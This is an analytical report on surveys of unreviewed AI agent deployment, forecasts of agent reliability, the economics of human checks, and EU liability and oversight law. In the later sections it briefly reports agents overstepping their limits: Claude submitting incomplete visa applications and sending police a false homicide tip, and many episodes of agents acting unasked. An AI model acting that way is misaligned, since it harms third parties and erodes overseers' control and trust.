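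Another survey result suggests that the July and August respondents did differ. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% in July to 59% in August. Plumb presents this as companies adopting the tools while trusting them less as the sole gatekeeper. However, companies rarely change their testing software that quickly, so a different set of respondents seems a more likely explanation.

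*The agent evaluation gap* (2026), VentureBeat's earlier survey of 157 organisations in June, found that 34% allowed unreviewed changes for low-risk agents and 33% were building towards them. Those percentages include everyone who answered, so the combined two-thirds should be compared with August's 47%, not its 56%.

Between June and August, the share already allowing such changes fell from 34% to 27%. Two random samples of this size could easily differ by 7 points by chance. The share planning to allow them fell further, from 33% to 20%, and the share ruling them out rose from 22% to 35%. So even if the two groups were comparable, most of the change was in companies' intentions, and there is little evidence that companies began requiring review for agents already working without it.

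### Agents that passed their tests and then failed

Automated tests replace a person in these arrangements. In an August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release reported at least one customer-facing failure in the past year by an agent or other language-model feature that had passed the tests.

The June figure was 50%. VentureBeat describes this as a share of organisations that run evaluations, but its breakdown includes the 8% that run none. Excluding them raises the June figure to 54% and reduces the increase since then from 11 points to 7.

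The survey's measure, "at least one failure in a year", also doesn't give a failure rate. If a company releases 200 changes a year and 1% of them fail, it has an 87% chance of at least one failure. We also can't tell from the survey whether a person had approved the releases that failed, or would have noticed the fault. The survey does show that releases can pass the tests and still fail, which is a reasonable ground for having a person approve them if that person catches faults the tests miss.

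### From none to more than half

The highest figures come from the research firm Vanson Bourne, which surveyed 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. More than half said that their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or complete whole processes with no human approval, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. The survey covered five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, which usually means scripts that carry out fixed office routines, such as copying data from one program to another. The figure for this kind was 56%, but such scripts ran unattended long before language models. The figure for chatbots and virtual agents was 59%, but this category can include systems that only answer questions.

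Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries. The Russian trade site Sostav.ru reported the results under the headline *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* ("Only 10% of companies allow AI agents to make decisions without human involvement", 2026). But according to the article's text, the 10% are companies where agents decide alone in several business functions at once. A company that lets agents decide alone throughout customer service but nowhere else isn't counted.

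Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, found that 15% of the IT application leaders it surveyed were considering, piloting or deploying "fully autonomous" agents. The word "fully" probably explains much of why the figure is so low, given that it includes companies only considering such agents. Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) used looser wording and found that 61% of leaders expected most agents to be "generally autonomous (with humans acting as oversight)" within four years. A company could plan to have someone read every output and still fit that description.

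To see how much a survey's wording matters, suppose an insurer has an old script that copies claims between databases, a coding agent that is allowed to release small fixes once automated tests pass, and a third system that drafts payouts for a clerk to approve.

| Survey | Published result | Would the insurer count towards it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | More than half | Yes, because of the script |
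| VentureBeat in August, in Plumb | 27% | Yes, because of the small fixes |
| Gartner | 15% | Probably not, as the agents aren't "fully" autonomous |
| Tata Consultancy Services, in Sostav.ru | 10% | No, because only one function has an agent that decides alone |

The insurer has changed nothing between one row and the next. The four results could all be accurate, and averaging them would be meaningless.

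Wording explains only some of the disagreements. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports a survey of 60 technology executives at American firms with at least $1 billion in revenue. None of the firms fully allowed agents to act autonomously. Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms limited agents to looking things up. Only 5% of retailers let agents take any action, and they required a person's approval.

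With no "yes" among 60 answers, the true share could still be as high as about 5%, but that is far below VentureBeat's 27%. The industries differ, which may explain part of the gap. The executives may also have left coding agents out of their answers, since coding agents do more than look things up. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 31% of respondents at companies of this size said their organisations were scaling coding agents. Company size alone doesn't seem to explain the lack of "yes" answers either. In VentureBeat's June survey, organisations with 2,500 or more employees were slightly more likely than smaller ones to allow or plan unreviewed changes (70% against 64%), though with only 57 large organisations this difference could be chance.

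### What respondents count as an agent

The software company ChapsVision argues that many corporate "agents" only retrieve information, and that calling them agents is "at best, aspirational marketing". ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* reports that 24% of organisations had deployed agents that choose their own tools and steps, excluding organisations still investigating or running pilots.

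Only 16% of VentureBeat's August respondents said their organisations deployed no autonomous agents. ChapsVision's survey used a stricter definition and found that about three-quarters of organisations had none in full use. The samples differ, but some of VentureBeat's respondents were probably counting systems that ChapsVision's definition would exclude.

The definition also changes the denominator. Suppose 10% of all companies let agents decide alone, and only 24% have real agents. Then about four in ten companies with real agents let them decide alone, so the practice is rare among companies in general but fairly common among those with working agents. This is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different surveys.

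Counts of agent use are also ambiguous, because use can grow whether or not people check the agents' work. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

### Hesitation, policy and habit

Some surveys ask about attitudes, which are a poor substitute for data on practice because a company can hesitate to remove human approval and still do it. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 90% of companies want to move towards autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. The article names neither the sponsor nor the number of respondents.

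An older survey has a similar problem. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services polled 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to "supervised use cases or noncore processes". The second answer groups companies that supervise every agent with companies that let agents run unsupervised on noncore work.

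The answers also depend on who gives them. In the survey of IT operations, technical specialists favoured supervision more than business and IT leaders did, and they were less confident in their company's governance of AI. Kobie (2026), in *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations*, likewise reported that people with technical skills were the most pessimistic. Executives know the company's policy but know less about daily practice than the people who run the agents. Surveys that mostly reach executives may therefore miss cases where staff informally check agents' work more or less than the policy requires.

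Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other technologists. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the share using agents at work had risen from 31% to 59% in a year, but that 63% rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's records, in which most Claude Code users had at some point switched off at least some approval prompts. Both can be true if developers count reading the finished code as intervention. The 63% may also include people who don't use agents at all.

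Hardly any of these surveys included a question about whether people do the checking that policy requires. Vanson Bourne's came closest, and 45% of its respondents believed that people at their company used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. These are managers' beliefs about other people, and the figure doesn't measure how often they skip checks. Still, it suggests that work can go unverified at a company that tells surveyors a human approves everything.

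Most of the organisations behind these surveys sell help with AI. The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the Harvard Business Review survey. Tata Consultancy Services and Deloitte advise companies on adopting AI. Avanade, another technology consultancy, probably commissioned the Vanson Bourne survey, since Avanade's head is the only executive quoted in Pogorelec's account of it. Such companies benefit when a survey finds that customers are ambitious but unprepared, and many of these reports include a similar finding. That is no reason to think the numbers are false, but the sponsors choose the questions and which answers go in the headline.

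### Larger samples that ask a different question

The surveys with the best samples don't measure how autonomously agents work. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large random sample of businesses. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that, in the Bureau's latest data, about a quarter of businesses use AI, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. In these figures, a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts the same as a lender whose agent approves loans.

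The Census figure puts a rough limit on the others. If 27% of AI-using businesses let an agent change live systems without review, that would be about 7% of all American businesses. Even this is probably too high, because most businesses are small and few have software teams like those of VentureBeat's respondents.

Gallup surveys employees rather than firms. Its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. Someone who asks a chatbot for a draft will usually read it before sending it, so much of this use probably includes unplanned human verification. If the 16% doubled next year, the increase could consist entirely of drafts that people read, or it could include many agents whose work nobody checks.

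## How soon: the forecasts and the reasoning behind them

Published forecasts for agents range from 2027 to the mid-2030s. Some of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI improves, and much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events. Few of those events would end human verification.

The fastest forecast with a worked-out argument comes from the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on November 10 that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. OpenAI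 aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Gartner predicted in June 2025 that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028, up from none in 2024. Karpathy's estimate of a decade runs to around 2035.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Could a person still check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over its human researchers | Probably 2027 | Yes, since the company need not actually fire anyone |
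| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Yes |
| Gartner | Agents make 15% of daily work decisions | 2028 | No, if "autonomously" means unchecked |
| Karpathy | An agent fit to hire like an employee or intern | About 2035 | Yes, as with any intern |

### Extrapolating from capability

In its strongest form, the case for an early date has five premises.

1. The length of task that agents complete half the time has doubled at a fairly steady rate since 2019, and it will keep doubling.
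2. As that length grows, agents also become more reliable on tasks of any fixed length.
3. What agents gain in tests carries over to real work.
4. AI is speeding up AI research, so progress will hold its pace or accelerate.
5. Once agents are reliable enough, people will stop checking them.

The first premise has held up well so far, and forecasts based on it have tended to be too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, extrapolated the trend to a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so at four months per doubling, uncertainty about agents'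 current time horizon can shift a forecast by more than a year.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), offers some support for the second premise. The horizons at 80% and 50% success grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days respectively. The test set was too small to measure horizons at 95% with any confidence, so the claim that 99% horizons grow equally fast is an extrapolation.

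The third premise looks weakest. METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Progress remained exponential on some abilities, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

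A fixed gap between tests and work would only cause a delay. If real-world horizons are 33 times shorter than benchmark ones, as Naam estimated for OpenAI, agents need five more doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. If the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct for it.

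OpenAI's own success rates allow a rough check. On two-to-four-hour tasks, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. If agents fail at a constant rate per minute of task length, their 50% horizon on this work grew 1.9-fold over that period, doubling about every seven and a half months. The four-to-eight-hour tasks give nearly the same answer. The estimate is loose because the mix of tasks changed, but it is closer to METR's long-run trend than to the faster trend since 2023.

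### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November because of the fourth premise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They report that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and they converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

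They then forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, using several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027.

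These dates are close together, but the forecasts rely on much of the same evidence, a lot of it about one company. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had failed to anticipate the result. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

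The August forecast depends heavily on its inputs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) no longer relied mainly on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an agent would need to replace a company's programmers. They instead based the forecast on how much AI speeds those programmers up. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that AI doubled their speed, that the extra speed would double every five months, and that full coding automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On those guesses, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times the programmers' speed without AI. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full coding automation in May 2028.

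If AI made programmers only 4% faster in August, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030. If the extra speed doubles every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, it gives November 2027. The staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would affect the growth rate less than the starting point.

AI Futures Project has moved its dates considerably, in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Changing a forecast when evidence arrives is sensible, but anyone planning around one of these dates can expect another revision.

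These models don't cover the fifth premise, about permission. The group forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its milestones describe what AI could replace. A company could therefore reach every milestone while still having a person approve each release.

### The wait for 99%

A simple calculation turns the trend into a date for reliability. Ord's half-life estimate, which assumes a constant failure rate, makes the 50% horizon about 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. An agent that now completes three-hour tasks half the time will complete them 99% of the time once its 50% horizon has grown 69-fold. That takes

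log₂(ln 0.5 / ln 0.99) ≈ 6.1 doublings,

or about two years at four months each and three and a half years at seven. Each further nine of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is 23 months per nine, which falls within the 20 to 30 months that Karpathy's recollection implies for Tesla. So the arithmetic behind the fast forecasts and the arithmetic behind his march of nines are much the same. They diverge mainly because METR's recent doubling time, if it holds for real work, cuts the wait to about 13 months per nine.

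Ord no longer believes that the failure rate is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, in which success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*). The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1 and appears to fall as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved. Dividing the number of doublings by *k* therefore gives a much longer wait.

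| Target success rate | Constant failure rate: wait at 4 or 7 months per doubling | *k* = 0.6: wait at 4 or 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 or 1.6 years | 1.5 or 2.6 years |
| 99% | 2.0 or 3.6 years | 3.4 or 5.9 years |
| 99.9% | 3.1 or 5.5 years | 5.2 or 9.2 years |

Someone who accepts METR's trend but requires 99.9% reliability can therefore forecast a wait of nearly a decade. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord leans towards Hamilton's on general grounds, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

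*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind a *k* of 0.6 can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent's failure rate is constant within each task but higher on hard ones. Among short tasks, the success rate drops quickly with length because the agent fails the hard ones. Among long tasks, nearly all the successes are on easy ones, so the success rate drops slowly. The combined curve looks like a falling failure rate even though the rate is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

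Other evidence suggests that the risk of failure can rise during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the performance of agents making business-style decisions could collapse within sixteen self-directed steps. In four experiments, Zhao had two open models do the same opening steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. Doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on those steps every time, and the longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the effect. The exercises were artificial, but they cast doubt on the idea that a long job is the same as several short ones in a row. An employer who tests an agent on one-hour jobs may learn less than expected about how it will perform in the first hour of an eight-hour job.

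The calculation treats all failures alike, although a crashed program and an unnoticed wrong payment do very different amounts of harm, which matters when deciding whether to check an agent's work. It also averages over tasks, although a firm could first stop checking the jobs that its agent gets right every time. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

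The calculation also assumes that people keep giving agents tasks of the same length. If they double the length of the tasks whenever the horizon doubles, the agents will still fail half the time. Users will choose between longer tasks and more reliable results, and capability trends can't predict which they will choose.

### Karpathy's list a year later

Karpathy's ten-year forecast assumes that an agent needs several abilities at once. Like an employee, it must think well, see what is on the screen, operate a computer and remember what a colleague said last week, so it will be fit to hire only when the last of these abilities is ready. He also gave Patel, in an interview, a historical reason for patience. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The project was "way too early" because the agent had no language model to build on and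 almost never stumbled on a success it could learn from. He thought the field had repeatedly attempted complete agents before the parts they needed existed, and that some parts might still be missing.

Progress in 2026 has addressed the items on his list unevenly. Intelligence has improved most where a computer can check the answer, as in code and formal mathematics, and METR's tests of evaluation design suggest it has improved less where people have to judge the result. Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents and the design error in MenuGen both fit this pattern.

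Current models can read screenshots, photographs and scanned documents, so inputs besides text are no longer much of an obstacle to office work. A year after Karpathy's complaint, agents can also use computers, though sometimes without the judgement this requires. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises a report in which Anthropic described actions by Claude that nobody had intended. Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website and sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

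Continual learning is the ability that has changed least. People can now tell an agent something and have it apply later, because products save notes and give them to the model at the start of each session. This partly works because, as Karpathy described it, the text in front of a model is its working memory, while what it learned in training is a "hazy recollection." But the notes don't change the model itself, somebody has to keep them accurate, and Zhao's results suggest that adding to the prompt can make the same steps less reliable.

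The argument's weaker premise is that an agent needs all of these abilities before anyone will let it work alone. That holds for a general assistant, but a refund agent may need neither a long memory nor original thinking. Karpathy also told Patel that shifts affecting the whole field come with "almost surprising regularity", and one reached coding within two months of the interview. His list is therefore a reason to expect a long wait for an agent that could replace any office worker, but it is little help in predicting when firms will stop checking agents' work in particular jobs.

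### The pace of institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. They give no date. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument at greater length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they argue that adoption trails invention by decades in safety-critical uses.

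For unchecked agents, the argument starts with the people who give permission, such as managers, lawyers and insurers. They want evidence from their own work, and they can collect it only as fast as cases come in. A hospital department with 20 suitable cases a week would need almost three years to see the about 3,000 error-free cases that establish 99.9% reliability. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts with each new model, and a new one usually arrives within months. The reply is that the hospital can run each new model on its old cases in a day. This shortens the wait considerably, but this testing can't show how staff will use the agent or what it will do when a record is missing.

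A second premise is that organisations have to rebuild their work around a new technology before they benefit from it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Coding agents are a modern example. In a study that AI Forecast Ledger summarises from Ars Technica, they increased the amount of code, but human review "absorbed" the gain, and the developers shipped no more finished software.

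That evidence also supports the opposing view. A firm whose reviewers are holding everything up can hire more of them, accept the delay, or review less, and reviewing less is the cheapest and quickest option. Dropping a check also doesn't require rebuilding anything. For example, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles approvals for three subscription plans on one day in August. The comparison with electricity works better for firms that must redesign a process before they can use agents than for firms that already use them and only need to change a setting.

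Kapoor and colleagues add that AI's performance on open-ended tasks has fallen well behind its performance on tasks with checkable answers. In their first experiments, agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving early, but it matters less for routine office work, where answers can often be checked.

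They also warn against assuming that institutions can't change. In medicine, for example, they accept that clinical trials may hold back new drugs more than discovery does, and ask how trials could become faster. They cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of caution that continued after safety no longer justified it. Their view therefore allows for quick change where people decide to reform the rules, and doesn't forecast several decades for every kind of agent.

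### Goals and market predictions

Sam Altman called OpenAI's March 2028 date an internal goal and said the company might fail to meet it. OpenAI published no calculation from which outsiders could derive the date. The date is still some evidence, because the company knows more than outsiders about its unreleased models and can direct money and staff toward the goal. But the date also helps OpenAI attract investors and researchers more than a later one would.

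At the doubling time of seven and a half months calculated above, OpenAI's agents would reach 99% on three-hour tasks in late 2030. At four months per doubling, they would reach it in late 2028. Both dates are compatible with the goal, because research tolerates failed attempts. If an agent can run ten experiments and recognise the one that worked, a high failure rate wastes little more than computing time. This doesn't apply to tasks like payroll, where an agent can't pay staff several times and keep the best attempt.

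Gartner's 15% forecast has a different problem, which is that nobody counts work decisions. If an office worker makes 85 decisions a day and a spam filter sorts 15 incoming messages, software already makes 15% of the decisions at that desk. Gartner's starting point of zero in 2024 implies that it excludes decisions like the spam filter's, but the announcement didn't explain which decisions count or how Gartner calculated the figure. The same announcement predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. Both predictions could come true, since the surviving projects could make many decisions.

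### When a check stops paying

The missing step in most of these forecasts is the decision to stop checking. For a firm that considers only its own costs, checking pays when

error rate × loss per error × share of errors caught > cost of the check.

Suppose an agent makes an error in 0.5% of cases, each error costs $2,000, and each check costs $2. Errors then cost an average of $10 per case, so checking saves money only if people catch more than 20% of them. Each check saves an average of $6 before its own cost if people catch 60% of errors, but only $1.40 if they catch 14%, about the rate among Anthropic's paid testers.

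A firm can therefore have good reason to stop checking because its checkers miss too many errors, even if its agent has not improved. The error rate in the formula is the rate that remains after any automated review. If software first removes 89% of the errors, the rest cost $1.10 per case, so a $2 human check would not be worthwhile even if it caught all of them.

The rule also shows why a single date for all work makes little sense. Under the constant-failure assumption, an agent's error rate on short tasks halves each time its time horizon doubles. The table assumes that the error rate starts at 0.5%, that each check costs $2, and that checks catch 60% of errors. It shows how long it would take for checks to cost more than they save.

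| Loss per error | Error rate at which checking stops paying | Wait at 4 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.7% | None | None |
| $2,000 | 0.17% | 6 months | 11 months |
| $20,000 | 0.017% | 20 months | 34 months |
| $200,000 | 0.0017% | 33 months | 58 months |

Each tenfold increase in the loss from an error adds 13 or 23 months. On these numbers, firms should already skip human checks where errors cost little, but checks on the most expensive errors remain worthwhile into the 2030s if progress is slow. The figures are invented, but other plausible figures would also give different dates for different jobs.

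Firms may stop checking earlier or later than the rule predicts. Checkers lose attention as errors become rare, so the catch rate may fall as the agent improves. With a $20,000 loss and a 14% catch rate, the wait at four months per doubling shrinks from 20 months to 11. Delays while work waits for review also make each check more expensive. But copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake, which is a reason to keep checking longer. A firm that could survive a hundred separate losses may not survive them all at once, and the average loss understates that danger. Managers may also keep a check for reasons outside the formula, such as training junior staff.

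The formula counts only the firm's own loss, and this is its largest omission. If a wrong decision costs the customer $20,000 and the firm $200, the firm will stop checking long before the customer would want it to.

### What can keep the check or bring it back

Liability law makes firms bear their customers' losses, which gives them a financial reason to keep checking AI agents' work for longer. The Air Canada ruling did this on a small scale. In the European Union, member states have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new product liability directive that treats software as a product. If defective software then injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data, its manufacturer will owe compensation even if it was not negligent. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as Jake Moffatt's in the Air Canada case.

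A legal duty of human oversight applies even where a check isn't worthwhile. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and exam grading, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

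The Act generally does not require human verification. A provider can comply by giving a trained person the means to intervene, even if no one examines each decision. The clearest exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for policing and border control. Most coding and customer service agents fall outside the high-risk categories.

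EU data protection law has gone further since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The law makes exceptions for contracts and consent, where the person can ask for a human to intervene. But that usually happens after the decision has taken effect, so an agent could refuse a loan without human verification, and a person might review the case only if the applicant objects.

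Incidents can reverse permission overnight, as Waymo's loss of the freeways showed. They have also affected developers. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. By then OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, and it resumed in October. After the visa and police incidents, Anthropic began cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. Each of these responses reduced what agents could reach, which makes human checks less necessary, so a firm that responds to an accident with a better sandbox may end up with more unchecked work than before.

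Developers can also hold back the models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. If this becomes common, the capability forecasts could come true inside a few companies while everyone else works with weaker agents. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, and their dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If their warning persuaded enough people to bring about a pause, the forecast would fail, but that wouldn't show whether its reasoning was sound.

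### Where the forecasts would come apart

The most useful early evidence is success on real work, such as OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks. Suppose agents are equally likely to fail at every point in a task, and the length of task they can complete doubles every seven and a half months. The share of these tasks they complete unaided would then rise from 35% in October to about 75% by December 2027. If the length doubles every four months, the share would pass 90% by then. A share still below half at that date would favour Karpathy's view that agents lack some necessary ability, especially if the failures are concentrated in work that has no automatic check.

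The forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher is close, so it should be easier to check than most. For the forecast to be right, a leading company would have to be able to do without its human researchers by the end of 2027. If METR's staff still find AI-designed evaluations useless a year from now, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about AI's abilities, which is a more basic error than misjudging the speed of adoption.

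The slow-diffusion argument separately predicts that institutions determine how long people keep checking an agent after it is good enough for a job. If cost determines this instead, two hospitals or two insurers with the same agent, error rate and losses should stop checking at about the same time. If one stops in a month and the other takes five years, the delay depends on institutions. So far this comparison is possible mainly in software and customer service, where errors often cause small losses and the law requires little, and where the slow-diffusion argument predicts the shortest delay.

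The evidence will be less informative about the dates that OpenAI and Gartner have given. OpenAI will decide what counts as an automated researcher, so outsiders will need to see whether people still choose the experiments and approve the results. Nobody can distinguish Gartner's 15% forecast from the other forecasts until somebody specifies which decisions to count.

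## How forecasts about agents have been graded

Some forecasts about agents, including the "year of agents", have already reached their target dates. People have graded them publicly and often come to opposite verdicts while agreeing on nearly all the facts.

### One forecast, two verdicts

OpenAI's chief operating officer said that 2025 had been the year of agents, but Newport wrote in January 2026 that agents had failed to join the workforce. OpenAI's launches of Operator in January 2025 and ChatGPT Agent in July support the first verdict, as does the fact that many programmers took up coding agents that year. Newport accepted that Claude Code and Codex were impressive at programming, but saw no equivalent for other kinds of work. To show how far the general products fell short, Newport described ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property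 website.

One bad session is weak evidence, but usage figures also suggest that ChatGPT Agent fell short of expectations. According to The Information, which cited a person with knowledge of the effort, OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. It peaked at four million paying users a week around its launch and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion. The same person said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent, so weak capability may not be the only reason for the decline.

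Both verdicts are consistent with the original forecast. A few coding agents at a few firms would be enough to meet Altman's phrase "join the workforce", but changing what companies produce requires far more. Because Altman wrote "may", no outcome could strictly have proved the forecast wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) nonetheless lists it as missed, along with three of the four other forecasts the site had settled by mid-August.

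A similar forecast got the opposite grade. David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, predicted that 2025 would bring "a whole new wave of what are called agents". A website that tracks predictions from the podcast marked this as right, citing evidence that included Microsoft's security agents, a consumer agent called Manus, and Salesforce's agent platform, which had about 12,000 customers at its global launch. The grade is correct on Sacks's wording, since a company can fulfil the forecast by calling its product an agent. But most of the evidence is launches and announcements, which don't show that anyone relies on the products. ChatGPT Agent's launch would also have counted, although the product lost at least three-quarters of its paying users within months.

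Changing a definition can also change the verdict on a forecast. Willison (2025) recalls predicting at the start of the year that agents were not going to happen. In September he adopted his tools-in-a-loop definition, under which agents had clearly arrived and his forecast was wrong. But he had based the forecast on doubts that anyone could fix language models' gullibility and that the models could replace human staff. Anyone who grades the January forecast by the September definition will mark it wrong without testing either doubt.

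In December 2025, Lenny's Podcast was already applying the slogan to the following year, with "2026 is the year of agents" in the title of *Inside OpenAI* (2025), an interview about Codex.

### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

*AI 2027* made many dated, numerical predictions, which can be graded more finely than right or wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculated a pace of progress for each one. If the scenario reached a given level in three months and the real world took six, the pace is 50%. In February 2026 the group put the overall pace at about 65%.

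That number depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the group averaged within categories first to stop them from dominating. It reasoned, sensibly, that the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The growth comparison also depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's original model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error.

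In August Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90% and used 75% as a working figure. They had removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the increase doesn't show that AI had sped up. Predictions with old deadlines may well be poor evidence of the current pace, but one of those removed had been far off. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and the actual best score was only 74.5%. The group's largest error was on public attention to AI, and it wondered whether it had picked a poor measure.

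These choices affect the forecasts derived from the grading. Kokotajlo calculated that full coding automation would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%.

An independent tracker run by someone who works on AI transformation in Hamburg sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions into six grades. AI agents gather the evidence, and the tracker's operator approves every change of grade.

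| Grade | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

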